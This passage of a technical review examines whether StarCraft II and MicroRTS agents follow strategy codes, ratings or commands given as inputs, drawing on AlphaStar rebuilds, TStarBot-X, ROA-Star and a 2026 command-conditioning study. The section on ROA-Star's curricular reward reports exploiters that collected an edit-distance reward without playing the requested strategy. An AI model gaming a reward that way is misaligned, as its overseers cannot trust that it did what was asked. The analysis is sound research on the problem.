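Justesen, González-Duque and colleagues posted *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* in July 2019, three months before DeepMind's *Nature* paper, and published it at a conference in 2020. They used 7,777 replays of Terran players facing Zerg. For each replay, they calculated what share of the Terran player's army units belonged to each type, counting every unit produced. Terran has 15 types of army unit, so each replay became a list of 15 shares. A player who made 60 Marines (basic infantry) and 20 Siege Tanks (long-range vehicles) would have 0.75 for Marines, 0.25 for Siege Tanks and zero for the other 13 types.

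They then compressed the 15 shares into two numbers with t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a plane. (The 2019 version instead names principal component analysis, a simpler technique, but has the same table of results.) A replay's position on this plane is its code. The researchers had first tried a single number, but very different armies could then have nearby codes.

Unlike AlphaStar's z, the code records each unit type's share of the army. It does not include the build order, buildings or total number of units.

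The network was small, with three hidden layers of 256 nodes. It received a description of the game and the two numbers of the code, and learned to predict which building, unit or piece of research the player chose next. As with z, the code was the same for every decision in a replay. When the network played, a simple scripted bot carried out its choices, managed the workers and directed the army.

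The network therefore made only the kind of decision that the code describes. AlphaStar's policy also had to move workers and control fights, for which z provides little information. Learning to use the input was probably easier for the smaller network, so its success would be only an encouraging sign for z.

### What changing the code did

The researchers sorted the replays into 62 clusters of similar armies, leaving out many that fit no cluster, and used the centres of four clusters as test codes. With each code, the bot played 100 games on one map against the game's built-in Easy Zerg opponent. A network trained on the same replays without codes played another 100. The table gives the average number of units produced per game. Hellions are fast, light vehicles, and Reapers are infantry that can jump over cliffs.

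| Requested code | Wins in 100 games | Marines | Hellions | Siege Tanks | Reapers | Distance to requested cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 | |
| Cluster 10 | 27 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Cluster 11 | 76 | 81.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Cluster 30 | 47 | 41.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Cluster 32 | 16 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

Only the two numbers of the code changed between the last four rows, so the differences in results show how strongly the network responded to the code over whole games. The network built an average of 81 Marines per game with the code for cluster 11 and two with the code for cluster 10. Games with the same code varied a lot (the standard deviation for the 81 Marines is 50), but with 100 games for each code, the gap is too large to be chance.

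A bot that survives longer also builds more units, so comparing each unit type's share is fairer than comparing totals. Among the five unit types that Justesen and colleagues counted, Marines made up 98% under the code for cluster 11, 11% under the code for cluster 10, and 84% under the code for cluster 30. The network without a code built 89% Marines, so the code for cluster 30 changed their share only slightly.

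To measure adherence, the researchers averaged the armies from all 100 games, found the human replay with the most similar army and measured the distance on the plane from that replay to each of the four clusters. With every code, the agent was closest to the requested cluster. An agent that ignored its code would end up in the same place each time, so it could match only one of the four. But the margin was small for two of the codes. With the code for cluster 30, the agent was 0.29 from that cluster and 0.31 from cluster 11, and with the code for cluster 32 it was 0.36 from that cluster and 0.42 from cluster 10. Averaging also hides differences between games, as it did in the unit counts from AlphaStar's league.

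The network seems to have failed to follow the code for cluster 32. A separate network trained only on that cluster's replays built 9.9 Reapers per game and almost nothing else, and it landed only 0.04 from the cluster's centre, so these replays were probably heavy in Reapers. The network that received the code for cluster 32 built an army unlike the one it built under any other code, but with fewer than one Reaper per game.

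This may be partly because the label comes from a finished match. Terran players can build Reapers early, so if a match ends after a few minutes, one or two Reapers may be the whole army. Another cluster contains players who made no army units, and most of those matches presumably ended very quickly. A label from such a match partly describes how long the match lasted, which the agent can't decide on its own.

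### One network or many

For comparison, the researchers trained a separate network on each of the four clusters. These networks mostly stayed closer to their clusters, at an average distance of 0.10 compared with 0.23 for the network with a code, but they won only 3, 7, 18 and 0 games out of 100. With 62 clusters, the average cluster had at most 125 replays, and the researchers suspect this was too few for the networks to learn to cope with unfamiliar positions.

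A good adherence score doesn't guarantee that a network plays well. The network trained only on cluster 11 built only Marines and had a distance of 0.00 from the cluster, but it won just seven games. The single network, given the code for cluster 11, had a distance of 0.05, built more than four times as many Marines and won 76 games. The distance compares proportions, so an army of 19 Marines gets the same score as an army of 81 Marines.

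In the paper's table, each of these agents was nearest to its own cluster except the network trained only on cluster 30, which was 0.31 from that cluster and 0.21 from cluster 11. According to the paper's text, there were no exceptions.

### Choosing a code between games

The win rate ranged from 16% to 76% depending on the code, but it averaged 41.5% over the four codes, almost the same as the 41% for the network without a code, so receiving a code didn't make the network stronger in general. The gain came from choosing the right code, which against this opponent was the one for an early attack with Marines only.

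To find this out during play, the researchers used UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. After trying each code once, it picks the code with the highest score before each game:

score = average result with this code + C × √(2 ln t / n)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Here t is the number of games played so far, n is the number played with this code, and C sets how much the algorithm explores. The second term is large for codes the algorithm has rarely tried, so early losses don't permanently rule out a code.

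| Code | Games played | Games won | Final score if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 11 | 59 | 47 | 1.19 |
| Cluster 10 | 14 | 5 | 1.17 |
| Cluster 30 | 18 | 8 | 1.16 |
| Cluster 32 | 9 | 1 | 1.12 |

The last column is calculated from the reported counts. An algorithm that always takes the highest score keeps the scores close together, and they are close here, so C was probably about 1. The system won 61 of its 100 games, 20 more than the network won without a code and 15 fewer than it won with the code fixed to cluster 11. Most of that shortfall came from the 41 games played with weaker codes.

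This method would be less useful against a person. The Easy opponent plays the same way however often it loses to Marines, but a person would prepare for them, which would make the average of past results misleading. In a best-of-five series, the algorithm would use four games to try each code once. The method could still have worked with AlphaStar's z, given a short list of openings like the 17 that DeepMind picked for its validation agents. But as Justesen and colleagues note, AlphaStar didn't adapt between games.

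They suggested searching the whole plane instead of four points, changing the code during a game, and using such a network to supply the first agents for a league like AlphaStar's. Robotics researchers have also studied the underlying problem of learning several distinct behaviours from a mixed set of demonstrations. One example is *Imitation-guided Multimodal Policy Generation from Behaviourally Diverse Demonstrations* (Zhu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2023).

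### AlphaStar Unplugged and the player's rating

DeepMind returned to learning from replays with a benchmark for offline learning, in which an agent trains only on recorded games. *StarCraft II Unplugged* (2021) presented an early version, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) described the full benchmark. The data come from about 1.4 million games by players rated above 3,500 MMR. To shorten the recordings, DeepMind kept only the moments when the player acted. The tool described in *Replay Data* later processed tournament replays in the same way.

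These agents appear to have dropped z. Mathieu and colleagues never mention a strategy statistic, and z is not in their appendix's list of the agents' inputs. That list may be incomplete, though, because it also omits the player's rating, which the main text describes as an input. A plausible reason for dropping z is that the benchmark scores agents only on how often they win, and AlphaStar itself had played its rated games without a requested strategy.

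Losing z might have mattered more for these agents than for AlphaStar, because DeepMind's main versions had no memory. Apart from their previous action, they could infer their plan only from what they had already built. A z fixed for the whole match would have given them a plan to return to. DeepMind chose the memoryless design because it won 84% of games against the built-in "very hard" opponent, while a version with AlphaStar's type of memory won 70%.

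During training, the policy received the MMR of the player it was imitating. For testing, DeepMind set this input to its highest value. Mathieu and colleagues write that changing the input controls the quality of the agent's play, but they report no experiment that varies it, so its effect on the win rate is unknown.

Their experiments with filtered data suggest why they wanted such an input. A policy trained on all 2.8 million recordings won 84% of its games against the "very hard" opponent. When they trained it only on players above 6,000 MMR, about 65,000 recordings, it won 65%. When they kept only those players' wins, about 32,000 recordings, it won 51%. Justesen and colleagues' separate networks had the same problem. An input lets one network learn the basics from everyone and still be steered to play like the strongest players.

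But the rating input probably didn't capture everything the policy could learn from the strongest players' games. When DeepMind fine-tuned the policy on games won by players above 6,200 MMR, as it had done for AlphaStar, the win rate rose from 84% to 89%. If setting the input to the highest rating had already reproduced those players' choices, fine-tuning on their games should have added little. Some of the gain could also have come from training longer or from using only wins.

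### An input that the agent ignored

DeepMind also gave one version the result of the match as an input during training, then always set that input to a win. The researchers report, without giving figures, that they noticed no difference in its play and that the agent seemed to ignore the input. They attribute this to two known weaknesses of the method: results depend partly on unpredictable opponents, and a policy that imitates whole games has trouble combining the good parts of different ones.

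The earlier arithmetic for fine-tuning on wins suggests a simpler explanation. Blizzard's system matches players of similar strength, so most choices barely change the odds of winning, and even a policy that used the input perfectly would hardly change its play. By contrast, knowing that the player's army was nearly all Marines is a strong clue to what to build next.

Three of DeepMind's agents still benefited from the game result by using it to train a value function. They then favoured actions that led to positions with a higher estimated value, either in further training or by searching ahead during the game. Their Elo ratings were between 1,548 and 1,578, compared with 1,380 for plain imitation.

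### What each input can ask for

A strategy code describes a way of playing, and a rating describes how strong the imitated player was. A user who sets only a rating gets Siege Tanks only to the extent that players of that rating tend to build them. With a code for Siege Tanks, the network copies everyone who built them, including weak players. A network could take both inputs, so that a user could request Siege Tanks played at the level of a 6,500-rated player, but neither project tested this.

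The rating is fixed before the match starts, so it contains no information about which attacks later happened to succeed. It therefore largely avoids the lucky labels that affect z and the army code. However, strong players in the replays nearly always faced other strong players, so a request for the highest rating also implies a strong opponent. An agent given that rating and tested against a built-in opponent may defend against attacks that never come.

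Both inputs become unreliable where there are few or no replays. Players above 6,000 MMR account for only 2.3% of the recordings in DeepMind's data, so the network may have few examples to learn from even for a rating that appears there. Ratings stop at roughly 7,000, so if a user requested 9,000, the network would have no examples of such play to copy. It might play like a 7,000-rated player or do something that no player would.

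In the plane of army codes, the point halfway between the Marine players and the Hellion players doesn't stand for an army of half Marines and half Hellions, because t-SNE mainly keeps neighbours together. That point may lie among players who built something else, or in an empty region. A user who wants the mixed army has to find a replay that contains it and use its code, which isn't possible if no player ever built that army.

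A code from the data can also be used in a situation that isn't in the data. All of Justesen and colleagues' replays were against Zerg, so using a code against Protoss would be new to the network even if thousands of players had used that code. Their tests already differed from the replays in the map, the opponent and the scripted bot that controlled the army, so they expected some mismatch between the requested and actual armies.

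## Giving the exploiters a strategy too: TStarBot-X and ROA-Star

Between 2020 and 2023, three teams rebuilt AlphaStar's method with much less computing power. DeepMind had given the strategy statistic z to its main agents but not to its exploiters, and these teams eventually gave it to both. Two of the teams also commented on whether a trained main agent followed the z it received, which DeepMind's researchers never did.

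### Equal strength with and without a request

Han and colleagues built TStarBot-X for matches between two Zerg players on a single map. Their league processed training data about a thirtieth as fast as AlphaStar's. They first trained a policy to imitate human play on 309,571 replays with at least one player above 3,500 MMR, then fine-tuned it on 1,500 replays with a player above 6,200. The resulting supervised policy beat the built-in Elite opponent in 90% of matches.

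The policy won 90% of its games against Elite both with z set to zero and with z drawn at random from 174 human replays, whose winners were rated at least 6,200. An agent that ignored z would have the same win rate in both tests because it would play the same way. An agent that followed every z exactly could also have the same win rate in both, if the 174 strategies together worked about as well against Elite as the agent's own mix. In Justesen and colleagues' network, the codes greatly changed the army but barely affected the average win rate, so only counts of what TStarBot-X built could show whether it followed z.

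In TStarBot-X, z also records the positions of the first 20 build-order items, so it can specify whether a building goes beside the enemy base or at home. Han and colleagues describe the reward for matching the build order as an edit distance and don't mention positions.

### A main agent with one favourite attack

Han and colleagues first built the AlphaStar Surrogate, which copied AlphaStar's league as closely as their resources allowed, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on either a Zergling rush or a Roach push. Both are early attacks. Zerglings are fast melee units that take few resources to build, while Roaches are sturdier and shoot. The whole league built few types of unit.

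The statistic z should have prevented this, because the main agent earned pseudo-rewards for matching z values taken from human games. Those values may be part of the explanation, since Zerglings and Roaches are both common when two Zerg players meet, and an agent could match most of the values and still look narrow. They can't be the whole explanation if one attempt ended with Zerglings and another with Roaches, which is the more natural reading of the description, because the z values would have led every attempt to the same mixture.

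Han and colleagues don't say whether z was set to zero in the matches they describe, so it may have been. If it wasn't, the main agent had probably stopped following much of the strategy encoded in z.

They blame insufficient exploration. This is consistent with the agent ignoring z, since practising requested strategies was one of its main ways to explore. An agent that tries a requested aircraft opening, loses with it and drops it has stopped both exploring and following z. With a thirtieth of AlphaStar's training data, the Surrogate may never have practised such openings enough for the pseudo-reward to outweigh the losses.

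It seems likely that this main agent partly ignored z. This isn't certain, because Han and colleagues don't report the average distance between requested and executed build orders, and their counts of units and buildings in the Surrogate come from the exploiters' matches.

### Exploiters that start as specialists

On Tencent's hardware, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to train for as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters did between resets. When exploiters were reset sooner, they were too weak to threaten the main agent.

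Han and colleagues therefore gave exploiters a head start. They fine-tuned six more copies of the supervised policy, each on replays that featured one unit or strategy:

- Hydralisks, ranged units that can shoot aircraft
- Lurkers, which attack from underground
- Mutalisks, which fly
- the Nydus Network, a set of tunnels for moving an army
- an upgrade for burrowed Roaches
- an immediate attack with workers

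The six copies each played 100 matches against Elite and built different armies. A "specific exploiter" starts from one of these copies and draws z from the same subset of replays. A KL penalty with a larger weight than usual keeps it close to that copy.

It isn't clear whether these exploiters were rewarded for following z. Han and colleagues write in one place that exploiters with a specialised start received the build-order reward in 25% of matches and the other pseudo-rewards in all of them, but in another that specific exploiters used only the reward for winning. If the latter is right, training never rewarded these exploiters for following z, and their starting weights and the KL penalty were probably the main influences on their strategy. In either case, the starting weights and the KL penalty pushed the exploiters in the same direction as z, so z's own contribution is unknown.

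Han and colleagues ran each league for a week on the same hardware. On the last day, exploiters in the league with specialists were using many more types of unit, building and upgrade than those in the Surrogate. Some of this variety was there from the start. An exploiter that begins as a Mutalisk specialist and is penalized for changing will probably still build Mutalisks a week later.

The main agents are better evidence because they didn't start as specialists. The new league's main agents did clearly better against the Surrogate's main agents, although the two leagues as a whole were nearly level. Han and colleagues suggest the leagues were so close because the new exploiters were still similar to ordinary ones after a week, and each had half the GPUs of a Surrogate exploiter.

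### TStarBot-X against people

The full run lasted 57 days, with one main agent and eight exploiters, six of which had specialised starting points. Exploiters no longer always restarted from a supervised policy, and could instead continue from an earlier exploiter that was winning 20% to 50% of its matches against the main agent. Han and colleagues also gave the main agent a few hand-written rules, and later a penalty for straying from a copy of itself saved about 12 hours earlier.

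Four people then played the main agents, all of them as Zerg.

| Opponent's rank | Usual race | TStarBot-X's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Protoss | 11–0 |
| Master | Protoss and Terran | 13–0 |
| Grandmaster | Zerg | 7–0 |
| Grandmaster | Zerg and Protoss | 4–1 |

Neither Master was playing their usual race, so the 11 wins against the Grandmasters are stronger evidence of skill than the 24 against the Masters. z was zero in half the matches, and in the rest Han and colleagues drew it from the 25 best of the 174 for that main agent.

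The measured win rates of the 174 values would differ by chance even if the agent ignored z, so ranking them doesn't establish that some worked better than others. The match results aren't separated by z, and with one loss in 36 matches, a comparison would show little. One Grandmaster remarked that the agent used diverse strategies from match to match, which could be explained by changes in z, randomness in the agent's actions, or its reactions to the opponent.

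With z at zero, and so no strategy statistics to guide it, the main agent still adapted to its opponents. In 100 matches against each of several specialised exploiters, it produced many Hydralisks against Mutalisks and more Overseers, which can detect burrowed units, against Lurkers. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the unconditional policy is robust and can use several counter-strategies. But they had also written rules directing the agent to prepare Hydralisks or aircraft after seeing enemy aircraft, and to make Overseers after seeing Lurkers, so part of this adaptation came from the rules.

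### "Partially" but "not perfectly"

The most direct observation of how a trained main agent responds to different values of z comes from StarCraft Commander, described by Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) in *SCC*. They trained it on Terran against Terran on one map. They took hundreds of values of z from human replays, drew one at random for each match and rewarded the agent for matching it. When they specified different values after training, they found that the agent played "partially according to the specified z but not perfectly".

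The team doesn't say how they judged this or how partial it was. They think the agent probably had too little data for each of the hundreds of values. The observation shows that z affected how the agent played, but that the agent didn't follow it reliably. The team trained the agent with its own settings, so AlphaStar may have followed z more or less closely.

Wang and colleagues also report that, with different values of z, the main agent won between 35% and 65% of its matches against itself without a z. Whether this is strong evidence that z mattered depends on how many matches they played per value, which they don't report. Their other tests used 100. If the agent ignored z completely, its true win rate would always be 50%, but testing 300 values in 100 matches each would still produce lowest and highest results of about 36% and 64% by chance. With 1,000 matches per value, chance would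 produce a range of only about 45% to 55%, and the reported range would be convincing.

They used these win rates to make better exploiters, with a method they call agent branching. A new agent starts as a copy of the current main agent instead of the supervised policy, then trains on one z or a small set, with rewards for both winning and matching the z. They could choose the z with the highest win rate to get a strong exploiter quickly. If those win rates were mostly noise, the choice would be close to random, though the copy would still start out as strong as the main agent.

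They could also choose a z because people use its strategy. Their example is the Reaper rush, an early Terran attack that is very effective when executed well. Exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty finding this rush and playing it well. Branched exploiters specialised in it, and after training against them the main agent could cope with the rush even when people played it. Wang and colleagues give no win rates for this comparison. StarCraft Commander later beat two professional champions 2–0 each.

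### Keeping a record for every strategy

Huang and colleagues chose z systematically in ROA-Star, their 2023 system for Protoss against Protoss. They extracted z from about 121,000 human replays, grouped the results by the edit distance between build orders and drew equally from every group, so rare openings were as well represented as popular ones among the resulting 193 values. The main agent received one of these values in 90% of its matches. In the other 10%, z was zero and the pseudo-rewards were off.

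During training, Huang and colleagues kept separate running averages for each z of the main agent's win rate and its "execution deviation", the edit distance between the requested build order and the one the agent carried out. They used the execution deviation to run the league but give no values for it in the text.

Both averages are needed to tell why a z has a high or low win rate. A main agent might win often with a certain z because the strategy is good, or because the agent ignores it and plays its usual opening. Huang and colleagues point out that a z can also have a poor win rate because the agent can't execute it.

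| Win rate with z | Execution deviation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent follows z, and the strategy works |
| High | High | The agent wins by playing something else |
| Low | Low | The agent follows z, but the strategy is weak or needs practice |
| Low | High | The agent fails to carry out z, or abandons it halfway |

ROA-Star has two new kinds of exploiter, which Huang and colleagues call "exploitative" and "explorative". Each exploiter keeps the same z until its next reset, whereas the main agent gets a new z for each match.

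An exploitative exploiter starts as a copy of the latest main agent. It receives a z from the 10% with the highest win rates, about 19 of the 193, and earns AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards for matching it. Because it already has the main agent's skills, it can use all its training to refine one good strategy, mostly by improving unit control. The selection uses only win rate, so it could pick a z from the second row of the table, where the high win rate comes from a different strategy.

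An explorative exploiter starts from the supervised policy and receives a z from the 15% of values (about 29) with the highest execution deviation, meaning those the main agent follows worst. The aim is to find out whether any of these strategies would beat the main agent if played properly.

At each reset, an exploiter has a 30% chance of becoming exploitative and a 50% chance of becoming explorative. In the remaining 20% of cases it trains without z, as in AlphaStar.

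### Stopping at the first mistake

Explorative exploiters needed a different reward because those trained with AlphaStar's edit-distance reward learned to collect it without playing the requested strategy. Huang and colleagues observed that on difficult requests the agent tended to build the common military units in the list and skip the few critical items that define the strategy, as in the invented example earlier.

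A shortened example shows how it happens. Suppose z requests a Stargate and a Void Ray along with ordinary ground units called Stalkers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Gateway | Assimilator | Cybernetics Core | Stargate | Stalker | Stalker | Shield Battery | Void Ray |
| Executed | Gateway | Assimilator | Cybernetics Core | Stalker | Stalker | Shield Battery | Stalker | Stalker |

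The point of the request was to build aircraft, and the agent has built none, but the edit distance is only 3. Under that reward, the later Stalkers and the Shield Battery make up for much of the missing Stargate.

The new reward counts only the correct items before the first mistake, so here the agent gets credit for three. To get more credit, it has to build the Stargate when the list calls for it. Huang and colleagues call this a curricular reward, because the agent learns the list in order.

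They also added a training loss for the item that the agent got wrong. It has the form −log π(a | s, z), where a is the action that builds the missing item, so training raises the probability of that action directly, without waiting for the agent to try it by chance. The loss applies only to decisions about what to produce, not to unit control.

To compare the two rewards, they trained exploiters on six build orders that the main agent executed poorly, then measured how often the exploiters built the last item correctly after getting all the earlier ones right. The rate was 0 for all six build orders with AlphaStar's reward, and between 50% and 80% with the new reward and loss.

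That is a large improvement, but the 50% to 80% figure covers only the last step. The exploiters may have completed the whole build order less often, because errors accumulate over the list. If an agent got each of 20 items right 95% of the time, it would complete the list in 36% of matches. Huang and colleagues report that all the requested items reached more than 50%, but the rate for complete lists could still be high or very low.

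The zeros show that the edit distance alone can fail to teach a build order, even to an agent that trains on nothing else. They don't show that AlphaStar's agents never completed a difficult request. Huang and colleagues chose these requests for their difficulty, and each exploiter trained for 4 × 10⁸ steps, a tenth of the maximum for a main exploiter in AlphaStar.

### What the conditioned exploiters added

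Huang and colleagues compared five versions of the system after five days of training. The baseline was their own rebuild of AlphaStar's league. In one variant, exploiters trained on a random z after 80% of resets, with AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards. This made the main agent more robust than exploiters without z did, and the exploitative and explorative exploiters made it more robust still. Across the five versions, the main agent's lowest win rate against the other versions' main agents ranged from 6% to 50%.

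The variant with a random z best isolates the effect of giving exploiters a strategy, because it left the rest of the league unchanged. The further gain reflects the combined effect of a better choice of z, a different starting point for some exploiters, and the new reward and loss. In a separate comparison, explorative exploiters alone did better than choosing z at random, and adding exploitative ones helped further. Huang and colleagues show one training curve per version, so it isn't clear how much these results would vary between runs.

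The complete ROA-Star also predicts the opponent's strategy from what it has seen and earns a reward when scouting improves that prediction. After ten days, Huang and colleagues compared it with their rebuilt AlphaStar.

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's lowest win rate against any agent in the two leagues | 1% | 44% |
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
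| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |
| Diversity score of the exploiters | 0.002 | 0.229 |

The diversity score is based on the average units and technologies that each exploiter produced in 100 matches against the same opponent. The distances between these records were converted into a table of similarities, and the score is the table's determinant. It is 0 if two exploiters are identical and 1 if all of them are completely different. The determinant shrinks quickly as similar agents join the group, so a score 115 times as high doesn't mean 115 times as many strategies. Still, ROA-Star's exploiters were clearly more diverse, and they used openings that the rebuilt league's exploiters never found, such as "proxy" strategies, in which a player puts production buildings near the enemy.

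The rebuilt AlphaStar trained for ten days at about 11,000 steps per second, which comes to a twentieth of the steps that each of DeepMind's agents processed. DeepMind's exploiters had much more time to improve between resets, so giving them a z might have helped less.

### Sixty games against professionals

After 50 days of training, Huang and colleagues tested ROA-Star's main agent against professional Protoss players. Three of them played 20 matches each, in two sessions a week apart, and could study the replays during breaks. Huang and colleagues asked them to try different ways of finding a weakness. ROA-Star won 12–8 against Cyan and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. Overall, it won 32 of 60 matches (53%), which is not statistically distinguishable from an even record. It also played two best-of-three series against herO, then ranked second among Protoss professionals, winning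 the first 2–0 and losing the second 1–2.

ROA-Star's win rate was highest at the beginning and fell as the professionals got to know it. Using z to request a different opening for each match might have slowed that decline, but Huang and colleagues ran these matches without z, so this remains untested.

### Searching with z or controlling with it

All three systems used z to find or create opponents that training on wins alone had missed. The evidence that z can control a finished main agent is weaker. StarCraft Commander had partial success, TStarBot-X has no published measure, and ROA-Star's developers relied on a record of deviations but gave no figures for it.

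One reason is that an exploiter can be useful even when it doesn't follow its assigned strategy. If an exploiter told to play a Reaper rush drifts into some other attack that beats the main agent, it has still found a weakness. If it finds nothing, the league's matchmaking will rarely choose it as an opponent, so it mostly just wastes computing time. But a user who asks a finished agent for a Reaper rush and gets something else hasn't received what they asked for.

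An exploiter can also get more practice with a single strategy than the main agent does. ROA-Star's main agent trained for 4.4 × 10¹⁰ steps over 50 days. Excluding the 10% of matches with no z, that is about 2 × 10⁸ steps for each of the 193 values if they are divided equally. A main exploiter could spend up to 4 × 10⁸ steps on one z before its next reset. This comparison exaggerates the main agent's disadvantage, because the main agent shares skills between strategies, but it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' explanation for why their agent only partly followed z.

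Better exploiters don't necessarily make the main agent follow z more closely, either. When the main agent meets an exploiter with an unusual opening, it learns to beat that opening, but the match doesn't reward it for playing the opening itself. Huang and colleagues could have checked whether the main agent's execution deviation for a z fell after an explorative exploiter had trained on that z, but they don't report this.

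Every z still comes from a human match, but a fifth of ROA-Star's exploiters trained without z, which leaves some room for strategies that people haven't tried. People seldom use large numbers of Vikings, Terran aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, but StarCraft Commander did so in its match against the professional TIME. Wang and colleagues don't state which z, if any, the agent had in that match.

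To measure scouting, Huang and colleagues had two main agents play 2,000 matches against each other, with a random z for each so that both would face varied opponents. They must have expected z to change play to some degree. But when they needed opponents that dependably used one strategy, such as a push with Void Rays, they trained a separate agent on a fixed z, as DeepMind had done for its validation agents.

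DI-star, an open-source Zerg system, offers variety in the same way, by letting users choose which model to download. The project's description, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, lists four reinforcement-learning models that favor different strategies: Mutalisks, an early rush with Zerglings and Banelings (units that explode on contact), Roaches with Ravagers, and a Roach rush. It includes no figures on how any of them responds to z. SenseTime, which presented DI-star, claims that the system reached the level of top professionals after five weeks of training.

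## A 2026 test of whether commands change behaviour

None of the StarCraft II teams published a test that changed only the request and measured the difference. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues described such a test in October 2026 in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, using MicroRTS, a much simpler strategy game. They trained one policy to follow 16 commands, and by the end of training it met the success criterion for each command about as often as they required. Yet two of the five commands they then tested had no measurable effect on how the policy played.

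### Sixteen commands

In MicroRTS, two players fight on a small grid. Workers gather resources and construct buildings, a base produces workers, and a barracks produces military units. Light units are cheap and fast, and they counter Ranged units. Ranged units counter Heavy units by staying out of reach. Heavy units are slow and expensive, and they counter Light units. Time passes in steps called ticks.

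The policy always has four commands, one from each group in the table, so there are 4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192 possible combinations.

| Group | Command | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | STABILIZE | Having a base, four workers and a barracks |
| | GROW | Gaining at least one worker |
| | HOLD | Adding no extra workers for 140 ticks |
| | DOUBLE_BARRACKS | Having a base and two barracks |
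| Army composition | LIGHT, HEAVY, RANGED | Producing at least three military units, 75% or more of the requested type |
| | LIGHT_HEAVY, LIGHT_RANGED, HEAVY_RANGED | Producing both types, each at least 25% of new units and together at least 80% |
| Posture | OFFENSE | Keeping the army mainly near enemy targets for half the time |
| | DEFENSE | Keeping the army mainly at home for 60% of the time |
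| | SPLIT | Doing both at once for 40% of the time |
| | FLANK | Having units on both sides of the line between the bases for 30% of the time |
| Workers | ECON_ONLY | Not sending workers on distant attacks for 60 ticks |
| | HARASS | Keeping a worker in the enemy's half for 40 checks in a row |

Each command opens a time window with a deadline of 240 to 1,300 ticks. The window ends in success, failure or a timeout. The success rate is the share of finished windows that end in success, not counting windows that a new command interrupts. Some commands have preconditions. For example, OFFENSE requires at least one military unit, and HARASS requires at least four workers.

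These commands specify much less than AlphaStar's z. But each has a yes-or-no criterion, and the commands can change during a match.

### How a command enters the network

The network turns each command into 16 numbers, which it learns during training, and joins the four sets into a list of 64. From this list it calculates a multiplier and an offset for each of its channels (a channel is a map of one learned feature across the grid):

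new value = (1 + γ) × old value + β

If a channel has the value 2 at one point on the grid, and the commands produce γ = 0.5 and β = −1, the new value is (1 + 0.5) × 2 − 1 = 2. Different commands produce different γ and β, so the same position can lead to different actions. The value functions also receive the commands.

The army composition command also affects production by a more direct route. A separate part of the network scores the Light, Heavy and Ranged units for production, using only this command and not the game state. A single-type command adds a fixed bonus to the requested type, and an additional training loss teaches this part to choose the requested units. The other three groups have no such route. Leenders and colleagues therefore built much of the response to HEAVY into the network's design, whereas the policy had to learn what OFFENSE should change.

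### Targets and multipliers

AlphaStar's designers chose the weights of its pseudo-rewards by hand. Leenders and colleagues instead set a target success rate of at least 0.8 for each command and let training adjust the weights. The policy is trained to maximise its game reward while meeting these targets. The game reward combines the match result with smaller rewards for actions such as gathering resources, attacking and ordering military units.

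Each command c has a multiplier λ, which determines how much its own reward counts in training:

combined advantage = game advantage + Σ λ × advantage for following each active command

Training first rescales each advantage to a common size, so a multiplier of 0.5 gives a command about half the influence of the game reward. After each round of training, the multiplier changes according to how far the recent success rate ρ is from the target:

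new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (0.8 − ρ)

Multipliers start at 0.3 and stay between 0.05 and 1. If the policy carries out HEAVY only 60% of the time, the multiplier for HEAVY rises by 0.002 per update and reaches 0.5 after 100 updates. A success rate above 80% lowers it again. If a multiplier stays near its maximum for 100 updates and the success rate barely improves, training drops it to the minimum so that a command the policy can't yet follow doesn't dominate training.

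The method worked by this measure. After 240 million steps, success rates ranged from 0.75 for HEAVY to 1.00 for DOUBLE_BARRACKS and SPLIT. Seven of the 16 multipliers were at the minimum, which means the policy met those criteria with almost no pressure to do so.

### Changing only the command

Leenders and colleagues then froze the policy and started every game with the same four commands. Once the policy had a base, a barracks, four workers and a military unit, they gave it either a reference set of commands (HOLD, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY) or the same set with one command replaced. They compared each game with the reference game that used the same random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices.

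The test also measured what the units did, rather than whether they met the command's success criterion. The table covers the first 300 ticks after the change, or fewer if the game ended sooner. Army position runs from 0 at the policy's own base to 1 at the enemy's. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Command | Measure | Success rate in training | Reference | With the command | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
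| GROW | New workers | 0.82 | 0.91 | 2.23 | +1.32 (1.00 to 1.68) |
| HEAVY | Heavy units among new military units | 0.75 | None | All | +1.00 |
| RANGED | Ranged units among new military units | 0.80 | None | All | +1.00 |
| OFFENSE | Army position | 0.79 | 0.469 | 0.463 | −0.006 (−0.017 to 0.006) |
| HARASS | Share of workers in enemy half | 0.79 | 0.109 | 0.088 | −0.021 (−0.067 to 0.023) |

The HEAVY command had the lowest success rate in training but the largest possible effect. OFFENSE and HARASS had slightly higher success rates but no detectable effect, and the small differences were in the opposite direction to the command.

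The policy also followed composition commands when doing so made it lose. Against a scripted bot called coacAI, it won all eight reference games, in which it built Light units, but lost all eight games from the same positions when given the HEAVY command. Against another bot, obiBotKenobi, it won all seven reference games but only one of eight with the RANGED command.

The test has 134 games, at most eight for each combination of command and opponent. Against coacAI, all 40 pairs of games were identical until the command changed. Only one of the other 67 pairs matched this way, because the other two opponents act at random from the first tick. The comparison against coacAI is therefore the cleanest, but HEAVY's effect is large enough to see without exact matching.

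Leenders and colleagues ran a paired test of five commands against four reference commands, but did not include seven other commands. They conclude that economy and composition commands change behaviour, but the paired evidence for economy is one comparison, GROW against HOLD. The evidence on posture is somewhat broader, because in a separate check with six units, the army advanced equally far under every posture command.

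### Why the success rates missed it

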